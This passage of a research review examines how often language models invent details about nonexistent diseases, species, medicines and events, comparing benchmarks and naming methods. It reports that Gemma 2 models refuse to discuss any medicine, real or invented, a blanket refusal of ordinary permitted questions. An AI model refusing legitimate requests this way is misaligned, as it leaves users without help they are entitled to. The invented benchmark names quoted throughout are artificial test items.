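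The difference between facts is larger in some individual models than in the six-model average. Asked about the same invented diseases, Gemma 2 9B gave a date for 7% and a meaning for 47%, while Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for 1% and a meaning for 38%. Mistral 7B invented a date for 33% of festivals and a meaning for 79%. Each of these gaps is at least about as wide as the gap between that model's highest and lowest categories on the meaning question.

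The ranking of broad types can reverse depending on which fact is requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented meanings slightly more often for terms than for entities, but it invented dates for only 2% of terms and 33% of entities. A benchmark limited to dates would therefore show a large difference between the two types, while one limited to meanings would show little. Labelling may explain part of the gap in dates, because saying that something has no particular date of origin counts as an abstention, and that response suits a technical term much better than an election.

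Most models do best on the existence question, but by very different margins. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they exist but supplied a place for 73% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of terms but 29% of entities, and it invented meanings for entities just as often. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, confirmed the existence of 10% of invented things but gave a date for only 1%.

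On a sample of 1,060 terms, Jung and Gonen also asked about etymology ("What is the Greek or Latin root of the term?"), applications ("What are the primary advantages?") and relations to other concepts ("Which other concept is most frequently confused with it?"). Models invented details more often on these questions than on those about dates and places. The suggested reason is that a date or place question needs a particular kind of answer, while many different things could pass as an advantage or a similar concept. This is a guess from the pattern of rates, and the questions differ in other ways too. For example, anyone can attempt an etymology for "entermolecule" by reading the word, but they can't work out from it when the word was coined.

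### Can one simple rule turn a name into an answer?

A study from Munich offers a way to measure how easy an answer is to fill in. It builds on *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which examines how models get from a thing to a fact about it. A model represents each name internally as a long list of numbers. For some kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, a single linear map (one fixed table of multipliers plus one fixed shift) approximately turns the list for any subject (Miles Davis) into the list for the answer (trumpet). Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 kinds of fact, which they call relations, mostly in a 2021 model called GPT-J. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model more than 60% of the time.

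The map failed for other relations. No method the researchers tried matched GPT-J on more than 6% of questions about a company's chief executive, even though GPT-J could correctly name the chief executives of 69 companies. Most of the relations that fit worst have names of people or companies as answers, and the researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for one simple map.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked what this means for subjects that don't exist. They hypothesized that a good linear map for a relation lets the model easily produce a plausible answer for any name, even an invented one, and that without such a map, the model has no easy answer and is more likely to detect that it lacks the information. (This study is separate from the medical benchmark MHB, whose first two authors are also named Lu and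 Liu.)

To measure linearity, they took pairs of real subjects and answers and put three quarters of them into a training set. For each pair they recorded s, the model's internal representation of the subject at a middle layer, and o, its representation of the answer at a late layer. They then fitted

ô = W s + b

where W is the table of multipliers, b is the shift and ô is the predicted answer. The fit makes ô as close as possible to o across the training pairs, with a small penalty that keeps the multipliers from growing large.

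The score comes from the remaining quarter of the pairs, which played no part in the fitting. It uses the cosine, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The linearity of a relation is

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The second term subtracts any similarity the subject and its answer already have, so the score measures only the improvement from the map. For example, if a landmark's representation has a cosine of 0.04 with that of its country and the map raises this to 0.98, the score is 0.94, which is the study's score for "landmark's country". The study's score is 0.92 for a star's constellation, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

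### Invented subjects for fifteen relations

Lu and colleagues built their test, SyntHal, by making up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, for a total of 3,000 probes. Seven of the relations concern people (father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport, playing position and university). Companies (chief executive and headquarters), landmarks and superheroes have two relations each, and products and stars have one each. The names combine parts from fixed lists, as in Dalete Systems, Tedoso Hall and Bolo-03459. The questions are plain, such as "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?"

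This design separates the effect of the fact asked for from the effect of the category better than the medical and legal studies do. All seven relations about people use names made by one rule, so a difference in how often models invent answers to "What sport does she play?" and "Who is her father?" can't easily come from the subject matter or the form of the name.

An invented name may belong to someone real, as in other tests of invented people. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only five of the 3,000 names, all superheroes, but one of the published examples is Emily Brown, a common name. The model should still abstain, because it can't know which Emily Brown is meant.

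Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions under the instruction to use "a single short phrase". Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers and agreed with human labels on all 200 that the researchers checked. Any specific answer counted as invention, even a hedged one. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of invention was:

| Model | Average rate of invention (%) | Correlation with linearity |
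|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87 | 0.60 |

Squaring these correlations shows that linearity accounts for between a third and 70% of the variation between relations, depending on the model. That is a strong link, but the estimate is rough because it is based on only 15 relations. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the set of relations at random, Gemma's correlation fell between 0.19 and 0.95 in 95% of the draws. Gemma's correlation rose to 0.80 when they left out one relation, a superhero's archenemy.

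In the published fit, which adjusts for differences between models and for how common the most frequent answer is, the rate of invention was about 15 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in linearity. On this trend, the rate should be almost 50 points higher for a landmark's country than for a company's chief executive, though individual relations can fall far from the trend.

The wrong answers also differ in kind. Asked for the constellation of the invented star Bolo-03459, a model answered Scorpius, a real constellation. Asked who runs Dalete Systems, a model named a "Golan Vekstein", of whom there is no public record. Lu and colleagues examined 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects and found that 81% were real things of the right type, such as a real but incorrect country. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. A high fabrication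 rate for countries and a lower one for fathers are therefore not quite comparable, because an invented father is a new fictitious person, while a wrong country is a real place falsely linked to the subject.

Models were also more accurate on linear relations when asked about real subjects, counting only the questions they answered. The kinds of question on which users have some reason to trust a model may therefore be the kinds on which it is most likely to invent details about something that doesn't exist.

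### Does the link survive in other models and with other instructions?

The correlation also holds in two larger models from the developer of Mistral 7B. It is 0.90 for Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters) and 0.58 for Mistral Large (123 billion), which invented details 64% and 68% of the time, respectively. The pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B has a correlation of 0.81 and an invention rate of 66%, compared with 0.58 and 21% for the chat version. The easy answers seem to come from pretraining, and later training seems to make the model refuse in many of those cases.

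The researchers also tested whether differences in the wording of the probes could explain the link. They pooled the four models, giving 60 combinations of model and relation, and used partial correlation, which measures the correlation between two quantities after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. Controlling for the length of the question or of the name left a partial correlation of about 0.68. They also had Gemini rate how convincing each of the 3,000 names was, for example whether it sounded like a nonsense word or a fictional character. Controlling for each of these ratings in turn left partial correlations between 0.67 and 0.70.

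Instructions had a much bigger effect. Without the request for a short phrase, Qwen's average rate fell from 87% to 27%. Llama's fell from 21% to 0.1%, which left too few invented answers to calculate a correlation. For the other three models, the correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.80. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, no model invented an answer more than 4% of the time. Differences between facts only appear when a model invents answers, and this instruction nearly removed them in these four models. The warning that Omar and colleagues tested had a much smaller effect, perhaps because their models first had to notice the invented detail among real ones.

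None of this establishes that linear maps cause invention. Lu and colleagues say that their findings are correlations, and that showing a cause would require changing the model's internal states and measuring the effect. Mo and colleagues did that for the endings of drug names, but nobody seems to have done it for relations.

### A good map, or just few possible answers?

A simpler explanation is that linear relations tend to have few possible answers. There are seven continents and about 88 constellations, but far more people who could be someone's father. Because there are so few continents, a model that must answer can guess one without any special mechanism, and a linear map will look accurate on them.

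Lu and colleagues tested this with several measures of how concentrated the true answers are. One is the effective number of answers,

exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of subjects whose answer is i. If four answers are equally common, the effective number is 4. If nearly everyone has the same answer, it is close to 1. Linearity still predicted invention when they controlled for five of the six measures or pairs of measures they tried. It did not reach the usual threshold for significance when they controlled for the logarithm of the effective number. That control and the differences between models together explained 61% of the variation in rates, and adding linearity raised the figure to 65%. The number of plausible answers may therefore be doing most of the work, with linearity adding a little or nothing.

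In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, a follow-up from the same Munich group, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on real subjects. They counted how many subjects share each answer and found about one for fathers, mothers and chief executives, and 189 for the continent of a landmark. The linear map's output matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father.

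The number of subjects per answer was only weakly correlated with how well the map worked (0.36 across 28 relations, which could be chance). A better predictor was how readily the model mentions the answer when prompted only with "[subject] is known for" (0.74). In free text, OLMo mentioned the right sport for athletes 69% of the time, but the right father for people in general 11% of the time. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity depends more on what the model's representation of the subject already contains than on the relation.

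That conclusion is hard to carry over to invented subjects, because the model has no information about them, but one detail of the method suggests how it might still apply. The linear map has two parts, one that depends on the subject and one, called the anchor, that is the same for every subject. Unless the first part is amplified, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same answer for everyone. The anchor alone gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes but the right capital for none of 22 countries. An invented athlete contributes little to the first part, so a model working in a similar way might fall back on a stock answer such as football. Rohweder and colleagues didn't test invented subjects, and their evidence is also correlational.

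PHANTOMBENCH only partly supports the idea that models invent more when a question has few possible answers. Models invent places more often than dates, which fits if a country is easier to guess than a year (although names like "Polish Amarante municipal election" also reveal the place). But they invent meanings most often of all, and a meaning has no short list of possible answers. Perhaps models invent more when they can produce something plausible from the name and the kind of thing alone. They can do that for a country because nearly any country is plausible, and for "hemophilia lymphoma" because the two words already suggest a definition. Neither is true of a father's name. This explanation would reconcile the two studies, but it could fit almost any ranking after the fact unless someone scores how easy the questions are beforehand.

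### How the choice of question can create a gap between categories

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model makes up a country for 80% of nonexistent things and a personal name for 20%, and the category makes no difference at all. A researcher writes 100 probes about landmarks, of which 75 ask for the country and 25 for the architect. Another 100 probes are about people, of which 25 ask for the country of birth and 75 for the father. The rates are then:

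- landmarks: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%
- people: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The results would show a 30-point gap, and a reader would probably conclude that the model is more careful about people, but the gap would vanish if both categories had the same mix of questions. A study can avoid this problem by asking the same questions about every category and reporting the rate for each question separately, as PHANTOMBENCH does. This method is still imperfect, since a question that suits an accident, such as "When did it happen?", can be strange for a legal term.

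The choice of question can't explain every gap, though. Rates of invention also differ between categories within PHANTOMBENCH's meaning question, and in HalluLens, where medicines and species get the same open requests and the model chooses the facts. In HalluLens, models invent less about medicines than about species, even though a medicine's use, dosage and side effects seem just as easy to make up as a species' family, habitat and region.

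## Do models learn more caution in some categories than in others?

Developers can make a model cautious about a subject regardless of what it knows about that subject. After pretraining, they train the model further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, which may teach it to respond to medical or legal questions with a refusal, a warning or advice to see a professional. Such a model might invent very little about fake medicines even if it couldn't tell them from real ones. Asking about real medicines too can help distinguish this caution from an ability to recognize fakes, because a model that is cautious about the whole subject should decline many of those questions as well.

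### Gemma's zero for medicines

The clearest example of such a rule is that Google's two Gemma 2 models refuse to discuss any medicine. Their fabrication rate in HalluLens was 0.00% for invented medicines, against 70% to 90% for invented animals, plants and bacteria. Because they refuse to discuss real medicines too, the 0.00% doesn't measure whether they can recognize a fake one.

Bang and colleagues entered 0.00 for the whole medicine category after reading some of the Gemma responses, without running the judge model. The figure covers 12,000 responses from two models over three trials. They could have missed a few descriptions of fake medicines, though probably not enough to change the rate much.

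The zeros affect the averages more. Gemma 2 27B averages 61% over the four categories with recombined names, the seventh lowest rate of the 13 models and below GPT-4o's 66%. Over the three groups of organisms alone, it averages 81% and drops to tenth lowest, slightly above GPT-4o. The zeros also lower the average for medicines, which is 25 percentage points below the average for animals with all 13 models but 16 points below it without the two Gemma models. One refusal rule in two models from one developer therefore accounts for about a third of the gap.

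A milder form of trained caution may explain some of the rest. The two Mistral models rarely decline to answer questions in HalluLens, and they treated 90% and 96% of invented medicines as real. We would expect this if other models' low rates for medicines came from caution that the Mistral models never learned. But the Mistral models also treated nearly all the invented organisms as real, so they may just be poor at recognising fakes of any kind.

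Gemma's rule also seems to be narrow. In PHANTOMBENCH, Gemma 2 9B gave a meaning for 47% of invented diseases and for 17% of coined medical words such as "Airsicol". The HalluLens questions identify the name as a medicine, whereas the PHANTOMBENCH questions only ask what the word means, so the word "medicine" may help trigger the refusal. The rule also may not have lasted into the next generation, since Gemma 3 12B gave a meaning for 73% of the same coined words.

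### Comparing invented things with real ones

Selectivity, the gap between a model's abstention rates on invented and real things, separates recognition from general caution. Suppose two models both abstain on 95% of invented medicines, so their fabrication rates are identical. If the first also abstains on 95% of real medicines, its selectivity is zero, and it is no better at telling invented medicines from real ones than a model that refuses at random. If the second abstains on 5% of real medicines, its selectivity is 90 points.

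Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained more on real names as well as invented ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to these models, because some abstentions about real things are sensible, such as when a technical term has no date of origin.

HalluLens allows a similar check because it includes two sets of questions about real Wikipedia topics. One set asks for a short fact, such as who played flute on a particular song. The other asks for at least a paragraph on a better-known topic. The table shows the percentage of questions in each set on which each of six models abstained, alongside its abstention rate for invented things (averaged over the recombined and model-written names).

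| Model | Invented things | Real topics, short fact | Real topics, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 83 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 | 57 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63 | 57 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B has one of the lowest fabrication rates in the benchmark, but its selectivity is only 4 points when measured against the short questions, versus 64 points against the long ones. The first figure is probably too low, because a model can know a song well and still not know who played flute on it. The second is probably too high, because Bang and colleagues deliberately left obscure topics out of the long questions. GPT-4o's selectivity is more than 50 points on either comparison, even though it invents details much more often than Llama 3.1 8B does.

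*KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models on real entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the entity 38.8% of the time. Llama gave a wrong description 30% of the time and abstained 31% of the time, while Gemma gave a wrong description 59% of the time and abstained on less than 3% of questions. By this measure the two models know about equally much, so the difference in errors comes from how readily each declines to answer. Some newer models abstained far more often, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on about half the questions and GPT-OSS 20B on 56%.

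GPT-OSS 20B declined more than half the questions about real entities in *KGHaluBench*, but at low reasoning effort it gave a meaning for 55% of the invented terms and 62% of the invented entities in PHANTOMBENCH. The two benchmarks word their questions differently and may have used different reasoning settings, but the contrast suggests that a model's learned caution may not extend to things that don't exist.

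There is also evidence that models can recognize fabricated items. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, uses the same question templates to ask about fabricated artworks and papers and about obscure real ones, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the fabricated items, in both art and research, and struggled more with the obscure real ones. A blanket rule against discussing unfamiliar papers would have produced similar abstention on both. The suggested reason is that fabricated items leave no consistent trace in the training text, while obscure real ones often leave a little. This fits the idea that models are most likely to invent details about subjects they partly know.

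None of these comparisons gives selectivity for each category. Jung and Gonen report it by model, pooling their categories, and HalluLens takes its questions about real things from Wikipedia generally, with no matching set of real medicines or bacteria. So we can't tell from the published figures whether Claude 3 Sonnet's low rate for medicines comes from recognising fakes or from reluctance to discuss medicines at all.

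### Specialised training and software

Medical and legal models are a natural place to look for caution learned in training, because made-up answers in those fields could do serious harm. Of the three such models in PHANTOMBENCH, only MedGemma invented details less often than its general counterpart, Gemma 3 4B. That improvement may not be specific to medicine, because Jung and Gonen tested each specialised model only on invented terms from its own field. If MedGemma also invented less than Gemma 3 4B about festivals and elections, a general shift towards abstaining would be a likelier explanation than medical caution.

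Model developers have little obvious reason to train more caution about one programming language than another, so a policy about subjects is unlikely to explain why models invent npm packages and Java interfaces at such different rates. Caution also varies with how visible the mistake is. Dasu and colleagues found that when a request misspelled the name of a real package, models accepted the misspelled name only 14% of the time, which suggests that they can detect a wrong name when it resembles a familiar one.

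Hedging is a weaker form of caution than abstaining, and it seems to become more common as models get more capable. In the software study, stronger models expressed doubt more often, but two thirds of all hallucinations came with no warning. Because the study counts hedged code as a hallucination, a model that learned to add warnings would not score better, although its users would be better off. The warnings would matter most in the 43% of cases where the code compiles and runs, since nothing else would alert the user to the false claim.

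### Size and reasoning

PHANTOMBENCH shows no simple relationship between a model's size and how well it recognises fakes, and the pattern differs between terms and entities. The table gives fabrication rates in per cent, averaged over the questions about existence, meaning, date and place, for the sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

| Model | Terms | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 | 27 |
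| Qwen 3 4B | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 47 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning effort | 29 | 42 |

Qwen 3's rates of invented details fall steadily up to 14 billion parameters, then rise at 32 billion by 17 points for entities and 6 for terms. Llama 3's rates also rise from its smaller model to its larger one, by 16 points for entities and 11 for terms. The smaller Llama invents details about terms twice as often as about entities, while the larger one does so about equally often for both. Conclusions about which type of name leads to more invention could therefore change with model size, even within one family.

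The jump for Llama may come from a loss of caution. In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the short questions about real topics, while the 70-billion-parameter version declined 52%. Bang and colleagues found that larger models generally declined less often than smaller ones from the same family. A model that knows more has good reason to decline less often, but answering more readily could also lead it to describe more things that don't exist.

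Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Jung and Gonen report that the reasoning models they tested had higher fabrication rates than the other models, although Gemma 3 12B, which is not in their reasoning group, had the highest rates of all. They had no pair of models that differed only in reasoning, so the higher rates could come from other parts of the models' training.

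GPT-OSS 20B allows a closer comparison because the same model was tested at different effort settings. Moving from low to medium effort cut the fabrication rate by 17 points for terms and 9 for entities, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 12. But at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before answering, and the rates count only finished responses. It finished just 25% of the questions about where a term came from. Of those responses, 44% gave an invented place, which is about 11% of all the questions about origin. The unfinished three quarters count as neither fabrications nor abstentions, and the rate could be very different if the model had finished them. At high effort it finished so few responses that Jung and Gonen reported no rates. Dasu and colleagues saw the same problem in software, where two MiniMax reasoning models sometimes used all 16,384 of their allowed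 tokens without answering.

### Does web search remove the differences?

Web search often leads chat assistants to abstain when asked about invented things, but Jung and Gonen didn't measure how often, and they give reasons why search may not be enough. A model can still invent details about a rare term when a search returns a few matches, because it knows so little about the term. In languages with less material online, a search may find too little about a real thing and lead the model to deny that it exists. For privacy or safety reasons, some organisations can't allow searches, and they often work in fields such as health and national security, where errors do the most harm.

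Giving models search could also change how the categories rank. A search for an invented bookstore should return nothing, but a search for an invented species with a real genus would probably return pages about real species in that genus, which a model could use to write a better-sourced false description. The same might happen with invented drug names that have real endings. This is a guess, but it could be tested with little more than a rerun of an existing benchmark with search switched on.

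### What developers report about current models

The developers of the leading models publish test results in documents called system cards, but recent ones say little about invented things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a test of factual questions on 41 topics, which the model answers without web search. Its score is

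net score = share of answers correct − share of answers incorrect

with abstentions counting as zero. A wrong answer costs one point, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

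Two models can have the same net score and differ widely in caution. A model with 70% right, 13% wrong and 17% abstentions would score 0.57, and so would a model that never abstained and got 21.5% wrong. Anthropic publishes the split into correct, incorrect and abstained answers, but not by topic, so the results don't show whether the model is more cautious about medicine than about history. They also don't show how the model responds to questions about nonexistent things, because every question has a correct answer.

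OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, and it doesn't give separate rates for invented things or for different fields. The separate health tests score the quality of answers to health questions and don't measure whether the model would accept a fake medicine.

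The closest published figures for a recent Claude model are second-hand. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists an 80% honesty rate on questions with false premises, up from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also lists 94% for prompts with missing material, such as a file the user never attached, and 85% for requests that need a tool the model doesn't have. One model's honesty rate can therefore differ by 14 points between types of false assumption. But a false premise doesn't always involve a nonexistent thing, and the notes group results by type of prompt, with no breakdown by subject.

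There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a model to be cautious in one field and then measured how often it invented details in others. The system cards suggest that blanket refusals like Gemma 2's are becoming less common among leading models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer needless caveats than its predecessors, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. If older models invented few details about nonexistent medicines partly because they refused to answer, newer models that refuse less could invent more, unless they have also become better at spotting fakes.

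Some caution now comes from filters outside the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same learned parameters, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra filters for high-risk requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These filters can block a response or pass the conversation to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 5 for biology in Anthropic's tests of this arrangement. They would probably let through a question about an ordinary invented bee but might block or redirect one about an invented pathogen, so a fabrication rate for bacteria measured on Fable could partly reflect the filters or Opus 5's answers. Anthropic ran its factual test on Mythos 5.1, so the results don't include any effect of the extra filters.

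## How much of the difference comes from the way the names and prompts were made?

Part of the gap between categories could come from the tests themselves. If researchers make the names for two categories differently, the rates may differ even when a model is equally prone to invent details about both. HalluLens and PHANTOMBENCH both have this problem, and it is more severe in HalluLens.

### Which categories got which kind of name

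| Categories | How the researchers made the names | How they checked for real things |
|---|---|---|
| HalluLens: animals, plants, bacteria | Swapped words between real Latin names | Searched the species database that supplied the names |
| HalluLens: medicines | Swapped words between real product names | Searched the list of 250,000 medicines that supplied the names |
| HalluLens: businesses, events, brands | Asked language models | Searched the web |
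| PHANTOMBENCH: terms | Replaced half the words in a real term | Searched a large text collection for exact matches |
| PHANTOMBENCH: entities | Joined a common phrase to a distinctive one | Searched the same text collection for exact matches |

In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues never asked a model to make up a bacterium, and they never swapped words between the names of real bookstores. Their results therefore fill only two of the four cells in this table of average fabrication rates:

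| | Recombined names | Model-written names |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and species | 58% | not tested |
| Businesses, events and brands | not tested | 24% |

The published data fit two explanations for the 34-point gap: the naming method could account for all of it, or subject matter could. A rate of 24% for model-written species names would point to the naming method, and a rate of 58% would point to subject matter.

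The comparison between animals, plants and bacteria is safer, because one procedure and one database produced all three sets of names. Medicines are less comparable because their names, though also made by swapping words, use words from product names, which gives results like "Kiwiflam Berry Transpules".

Jung and Gonen used one procedure for terms, such as diseases, and another for entities, such as festivals, so the difference between diseases and festivals in PHANTOMBENCH could come partly from the procedures. Eleven of their 12 entity categories are kinds of event, and they used the same procedure, check and style of question for all eleven. The 17-point gap between festivals (42%) and elections (25%) on the meaning question therefore can't come from a change of method, though the method may suit some kinds of event better than others.

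### Which model wrote the names?

When Bang and colleagues asked models to invent names, they said the events were part of a work of fiction and the businesses and brands were new ventures. All three requests included the sentence "I want it to sound familiar."

*MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark on how a model's memory affects its reasoning about a document, replaces the real names in documents with invented ones. They must be plausible but look clearly invented. The instructions rule out real surnames, cities and nationalities, small edits of famous names, and real roots with a short ending added. "Polish Amarante municipal election", from PHANTOMBENCH, would break these rules because it contains a nationality and the name of a real town. Names written under the stricter *MemoReason* rules would probably be easier for a model to identify as invented.

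When Bang and colleagues had a single model write all the names, the fabrication rates also depended on which model they used. Mistral Nemo had its lowest rate, 74.62%, on names it had written itself, and the researchers observe that models often recognise that their own inventions don't exist. But names written by Llama 3.1 405B were harder for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B itself, so a model's familiarity with its own inventions can't fully explain the differences. Some models may write more convincing names than others.

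The written account gives only that one rate, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is. The effect looks small for Mistral Nemo, because its rate on the final set of names was 76.12%. But a model that accepts three quarters of all invented names may not be very sensitive to who wrote them.

To reduce the effect, the researchers used a round-robin of three models (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo), in which two models propose names and the third combines them. They ran three rounds of 650 names each. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the writers, three tested models kept the same ranking. This is weak evidence, because three models can be ranked in only six ways, and the ranking could stay the same even if all the rates rose or fell together. The round-robin also can't fill the empty cells in the table above, since it averages over writers without showing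 how model-written names compare with recombined ones.

### Natural names and garbled ones

Jung and Gonen have a program build every name, so they don't need to choose a writer. For entities, the program counts two- and three-word phrases in the real names of a category. Frequent phrases, such as "Battle for", become patterns, and rarer words or phrases, such as "Wagner", become distinctive parts. If a pattern begins or ends with a preposition or article, the program attaches a distinctive part there. Otherwise, each side has a 30% chance of getting one.

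To invent a term, the program replaces the first or last half of the words in a real one. When it blends words, it cuts them at common prefixes and suffixes so that the blends look like real vocabulary.

The entity procedure doesn't check that the names it produces are grammatical, and they vary a lot in quality. The table shows eight examples, with each category's average fabrication rate on the meaning question. The first four read like real names and the other four are garbled.

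| Example | Category | Category's average rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival | Festivals | 42 |
| Dock Hill miners' strike | Social issues | 34 |
| London Runway International Auto Fashion Show | Shows and exhibitions | 28 |
| Polish Amarante municipal election | Elections | 25 |
| triathlon at the Shooting Championships | Sport events | 37 |
| Hama Battle of Fort | Historical events | 33 |
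| Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital | Conferences | 31 |
| Rock The Great Crime | Creative works and places | 29 |

The two groups average 32% and 33%, so there is no sign here that garbled names make models less likely to invent details. But one example is weak evidence about a category with up to 4,488 names. A better test would rate how convincing each name in a category is, then compare how often models invent details about the convincing and unconvincing ones.

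Jung and Gonen collected ratings, though for a different purpose. Two fluent English speakers scored invented and rare real names from 1 to 5 on plausibility (whether the name looks realistic) and specificity (whether it picks out something particular, unlike "purple vegetable"). Invented entities averaged 2.64 for specificity and rare real ones averaged 3.62, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For plausibility, the averages were 3.71 and 4.29, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Invented and real terms did not differ significantly on either measure, and the invented ones scored slightly higher on plausibility (3.89 against 3.50).

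Invented entities may therefore be vaguer than the rare real things they are meant to resemble. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the rates. A model might treat "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" as a vague description and ask for context, or it might explain in general terms what such a triathlon involves.

The ratings are also rough. They cover only 50 terms and 60 entities, and the two raters agreed on the plausibility of terms barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings are pooled across categories, so we can't tell from them whether festivals have more convincing names than elections.

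### Names that are half real

Many invented names contain a real part, and a model's response can be accurate about that part. In the HalluLens response about the invented *Psychomyiella retortus*, for example, most of the sentences about caddisflies may be true, but the claim that this species exists is false.

The real part of a name doesn't always lead to true facts. One of the labelled examples that Bang and colleagues give their judge model is a response that calls *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus* an earthworm, but *Cheumatopsyche* is another genus of caddisflies.

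A familiar part of a name can also lead a model to invent a related event. Jung and Gonen asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, combining a real airline with a type of accident. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B's answer expressed doubt that the crash was widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. Qwen 3 8B's answer expressed similar doubt but mentioned a Delta plane delayed by a derailment near Atlanta.

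Categories could differ because some invented names give a model more real information to describe. An invented species nearly always has real relatives, while an invented bookstore in Hong Kong offers little real to describe beyond the city. If a model describes the genus, the label on its response can depend on a single sentence saying that it can't find the species.

### Some "invented" things may be real

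The existence checks vary in how many real things they miss. The species check uses a database of about 145,000 records, but biologists have described roughly two million species, so a swapped name could belong to a real species that isn't in the database.

One of the labelled examples for medicines may use the name of a real product. The judge's instructions include a response that describes "Acivir Cream" as an antiviral for herpes, labelled as belief in a nonexistent medicine. The Indian company Cipla sells a real herpes drug, aciclovir, under the brand name Acivir, including as a cream, so the response looks correct.

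Jung and Gonen search a much larger source, the Dolma text collection, in four styles of capitalisation. But the search finds only exact strings, so it would miss a real battle if the program had scrambled the word order of its name. It also misses events after 2023, when the collection ends. And it can classify a term as nonexistent because nobody has written it, even though it describes something real. For example, levamisole is a drug that can damage the skin, so a model could reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin reaction to it, but that explanation counts as a fabrication.

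Mo and colleagues found that 37 of their 653 real drug names (5.7%) never occur in the training text of OLMo 3, so even a very large collection of text can lack real names. When they checked their fake drug names on Google, they looked at only the first ten results for each.

The effect on a rate is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of supposedly invented things that are real, *f* the fabrication rate for the truly invented ones, and *a* the rate at which the model accepts the real ones. Then

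measured rate = (1 − s) × f + s × a

With s = 5%, f = 20% and a = 90%, the measured rate is 19% + 4.5% = 23.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. Errors of this size could reorder categories with similar rates, such as diseases (47%) and festivals (42%) in PHANTOMBENCH, but they are far too small to explain the big gaps in HalluLens. The measured rates there are 78% for bacteria and 54% for animals. Suppose none of the invented animals are real, so that 54% is their true rate, and the true rate for bacteria is no higher. Then more than half of the "invented" bacteria would have to be real to produce the measured 78%, even if models accepted every real one.

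### Questions that change with the category

Bang and colleagues use the same ten question templates throughout, but questions about businesses and events also name a city or country, while those about species and medicines don't.

In PHANTOMBENCH, the wording of a question depends on the kind of thing it is about. A meaning question might be "What do you know about the event 'X'?" for an invented festival, "What is 'X'?" for a creative work or place, and "What does 'X' mean?" for a legal term. Only the first identifies what kind of thing X is. Questions about location vary even more. "Where did the event 'X' happen?" requires a location, but "Where is the term 'X' commonly used?" can be answered with "in medicine".

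These differences are in addition to the effect of the attribute. The 21-point effect of wording in the software study is the gap between requests for an example for "internal docs" and requests phrased as questions. Its 95% interval is wide, from 8 to 34 points. Each request has only one wording, so Dasu and colleagues couldn't compare the same request in two forms.

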